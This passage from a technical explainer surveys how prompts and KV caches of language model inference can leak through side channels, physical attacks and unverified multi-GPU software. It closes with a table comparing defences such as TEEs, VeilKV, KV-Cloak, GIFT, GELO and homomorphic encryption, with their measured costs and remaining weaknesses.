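A language model's large matrix multiplications use the same memory whatever the prompt contains, but the surrounding software may not. For example, the tokenizer looks up pieces of the prompt in a table, so the addresses it reads depend on the text. In 2026, the TDXRay attack showed that side channels can reveal information from language model inference inside Intel TDX.

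GELO, OpenPcc and GIFT all leave side channels out of their security analyses. Encrypting the stored cache doesn't protect the prompt from side channels, because the program has to handle the prompt in readable form before a cache exists. Developers can write the tokenizer so that it reads memory in the same pattern for every text, though this makes it somewhat slower, but they would have to do the same for every other part of the program that depends on the prompt.

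Physical attacks are a particular concern in the cloud because the operator owns the machine and can work on it undisturbed. Main memory is on separate modules, where equipment could record or alter the encrypted traffic. The GPU's memory is unencrypted, but it is much harder to reach because it is inside the same package as the chip. If an attacker extracted the key a processor uses to sign its reports, a fake TEE could pass a check like OpenPcc's, and the user's device would send its prompt to an unprotected machine.

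Servers with several GPUs have another gap. On the B300, the operator controls the software that routes data between GPUs, and Yin and Wang found that customers can't yet verify that software or its settings.

The right protection depends mainly on who might read the cache. The table compares the options, including those from earlier sections.

| Who might read the data | Protection | Measured cost | Remaining weakness |
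|---|---|---|---|
| Another app on the same phone | Driver fix that clears GPU memory | Varies by device | Many devices may lack the fix |
| A phone's operating system | Whole model in TrustZone | 0.6 to 6.3% slower generation | The system can read text typed into ordinary apps |
| Someone with access to shared storage | LMCache encryption | 29 bytes per chunk; delay not measured | Main memory is readable; file names reveal shared content |
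| The operator of memory outside the TEE | VeilKV | 103 to 555 ms to protect, 37 to 494 ms to restore | Prototype key management; the model still needs a TEE |
| The same operator | KV-Cloak | 32 to 33 ms to protect, 50 to 52 ms to restore | Broken if the attacker can submit prompts under the same secrets |
| The operator of the whole server | Confidential virtual machine and GPU | 4 to 8% lower throughput on H100; 13 to 27% on B300 before tuning | Side channels and physical attacks |
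| Another customer who exploits the serving software | GIFT | Up to 4.1% lower throughput, or 10.7% with TEEs | Side channels; partly manual rules |
| The operator of an ordinary GPU that assists a TEE | GELO | 20 to 50% overhead in one test; 5.5 times slower in another | No security proof; an attacker may be able to test guesses |
| A server with no trusted hardware | Homomorphic encryption (Cachemir) | Up to 100 seconds per token | Too slow for conversation; a dishonest server can give wrong answers |
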